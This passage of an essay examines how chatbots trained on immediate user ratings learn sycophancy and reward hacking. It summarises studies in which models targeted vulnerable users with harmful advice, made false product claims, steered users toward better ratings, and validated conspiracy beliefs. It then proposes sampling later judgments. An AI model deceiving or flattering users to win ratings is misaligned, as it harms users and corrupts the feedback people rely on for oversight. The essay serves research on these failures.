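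In another setting, 2% of the simulated users gave high ratings to harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and gave them such advice, while still treating the others well. Average figures would hardly show this. If 2% of users end up 2 points less satisfied on a five-point scale, the overall average falls by only 0.04. Those users would also have given higher ratings at the time of the conversation.

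Williams and colleagues tried two remedies: mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, and using another language model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped only partly. With filtering, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models. The experiments involved no real users, so they show what training on this kind of feedback can produce but don't measure how often real feedback has these faults.

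### Judging with simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates the user's decision after receiving advice and the outcome of that decision. The evaluator then rates the conversation knowing both.

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Suppose a television is worth 0.8 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot falsely says that it does, and the customer is 95% sure this is true. Their expected value is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71, so they are pleased with the advice, but the television's true value to them is −1. In *RLHS*, the outcome comes from a simulation that does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the false claim can't improve it.

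In the main experiments, a chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers gave each outcome a utility score. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Language models played both the customers and the evaluators, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

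With PPO and immediate feedback, the chatbot's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility was −0.71. Because no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that did not meet their needs. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Simulating the outcomes with a smaller, less accurate model still produced a utility of 0.12.

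The researchers then had 200 people shop with two versions of the chatbot, both trained with DPO, and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
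| Regret rate, measured by returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference of 0.05 in the first row could easily be due to chance with groups of 100. An A/B test of satisfaction at the end of the chat would have shown no clear difference between the two chatbots, although one was much worse for its users.

The study tested hindsight under easy conditions, because the researchers told participants what to look for and the new information was a fact about the product. This made the target well defined, though hard for the customer to check. Advice about a friendship cannot be checked against a table of features, and a simulator would have to guess both how the friend will react and how the user will feel about it. People who bought nothing received no new information, so the study could not detect whether a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase.

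There is some evidence of transfer. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback. On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the three models scored 0.667, 0.685 and 0.700, in the same order, a much smaller improvement.

### Objections to relying on later judgments

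Few users provide later judgments, and those who do may not be representative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users regret following some advice. If 10% of them and 4% of the 800 satisfied users answer a follow-up question, the developer receives 20 regretful answers and 32 satisfied ones. The apparent regret rate is 38%, almost twice the true rate of 20%.

It is also hard to tell how much of an outcome was due to the advice. Someone who changed jobs may have asked a chatbot about it a dozen times and also talked to friends. They never learn what would have happened with different advice. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant solves part of this problem. If one group is more satisfied three months later, the difference is probably due to the version, even if no one can trace it to a particular answer.

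Waiting longer captures more of the consequences but makes them harder to attribute. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a comparison of two policies can miss if it stops after N steps:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With monthly rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, total value can differ by at most 10 points. A judgment after six months could miss up to 4.8 of them, and one after two years up to 0.7. These are worst cases, and most advice about a purchase or a speech shows its effects much sooner.

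Later judgments can be mistaken too. Luck can lead people to condemn sensible advice or praise poor advice, and they may never discover the harm that advice caused. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often with immediate regret. But they also found a similar number of users who had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had validated, and most of these users still believed them. A policy can also learn to influence later feedback. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, users rated the chatbot again after acting on its advice, and it learned to steer them towards actions that would produce a better rating. The researchers concede that this setting was unrealistic.

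The hardest objection is that the developer may have no right to overrule what users say they like. If those users later say they would have preferred the candid answer, the developer can appeal to that later judgment. If only outsiders disapprove, the developer needs another reason, such as a false statement in the answer or harm to someone else. Cheng and colleagues' results support the appeal to harm, because a person who doesn't receive an apology also has a stake in the conflict. Neither reason applies to someone who wants comfort after a bereavement and has no decision to make. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even with good intentions.

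How much agreement is appropriate also depends on the assistant's role. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewards based on user preference but raises questions about the methods of Cheng and colleagues' study. In their response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their study compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and they leave open whether close friends would have been more or less supportive.

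### Sampling later judgments

Developers don't need a later judgment of every conversation. A small random sample can show whether momentary approval is a safe guide for a given kind of request:

1. Choose requests that lead to a decision, such as advice about money, work or relationships. Ask users at the time whether they agree to a follow-up, and record their immediate rating.
2. Randomly assign the users to the current version of the assistant and the proposed one. Include people who reject the advice, because they can also lose by it.
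3. Set the delay by the decision. A day is enough for a wedding speech, while a change of job may need several months.
4. Ask what the person did and what happened. Then show them the original answer beside an alternative, in random order and without their earlier rating, and ask which they would rather have received.
5. Ask separately which answer was better given what anyone could have known at the time. This helps to distinguish bad advice from bad luck.
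6. Put the same comparison to a randomly chosen group twice before they act. Their changes of mind measure ordinary rater error.
7. Try harder to reach a random subset of those who don't reply, and compare their answers with the rest.

Suppose 15% of people reverse their choice before acting and 35% do so afterwards. With 400 people in each group, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about six points. If people switch towards the flattering answer as often as away from it, the momentary labels are noisy but not biased towards flattery. But if nearly all the reversals favour the candid answer, the developer should delay the release and find out why.

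The remedy depends on why people changed their minds. If they did so because the answer contained a false claim, the developer can check such claims directly and discard the affected labels. If they had the facts but came to value candour, the developer should give momentary approval less weight for that kind of request. The developer can also keep the existing reward model and fit a small correction to the later judgments, much as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected hand-written rewards. In the wedding example, the correction would lower A's score relative to B's by 0.85 + 1.39 = 2.24. If people still disagree after seeing the consequences, letting them choose between support and criticism through a setting is easier to justify than giving everyone the same answer.

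Developers should also examine results for small groups, such as users who rely heavily on the assistant, because a good average can hide serious harm to 2% of users. They should keep some of the later judgments out of training. A policy trained on all of them could learn to please people at the follow-up too, and the developer would again be testing it with the signal used to train it.
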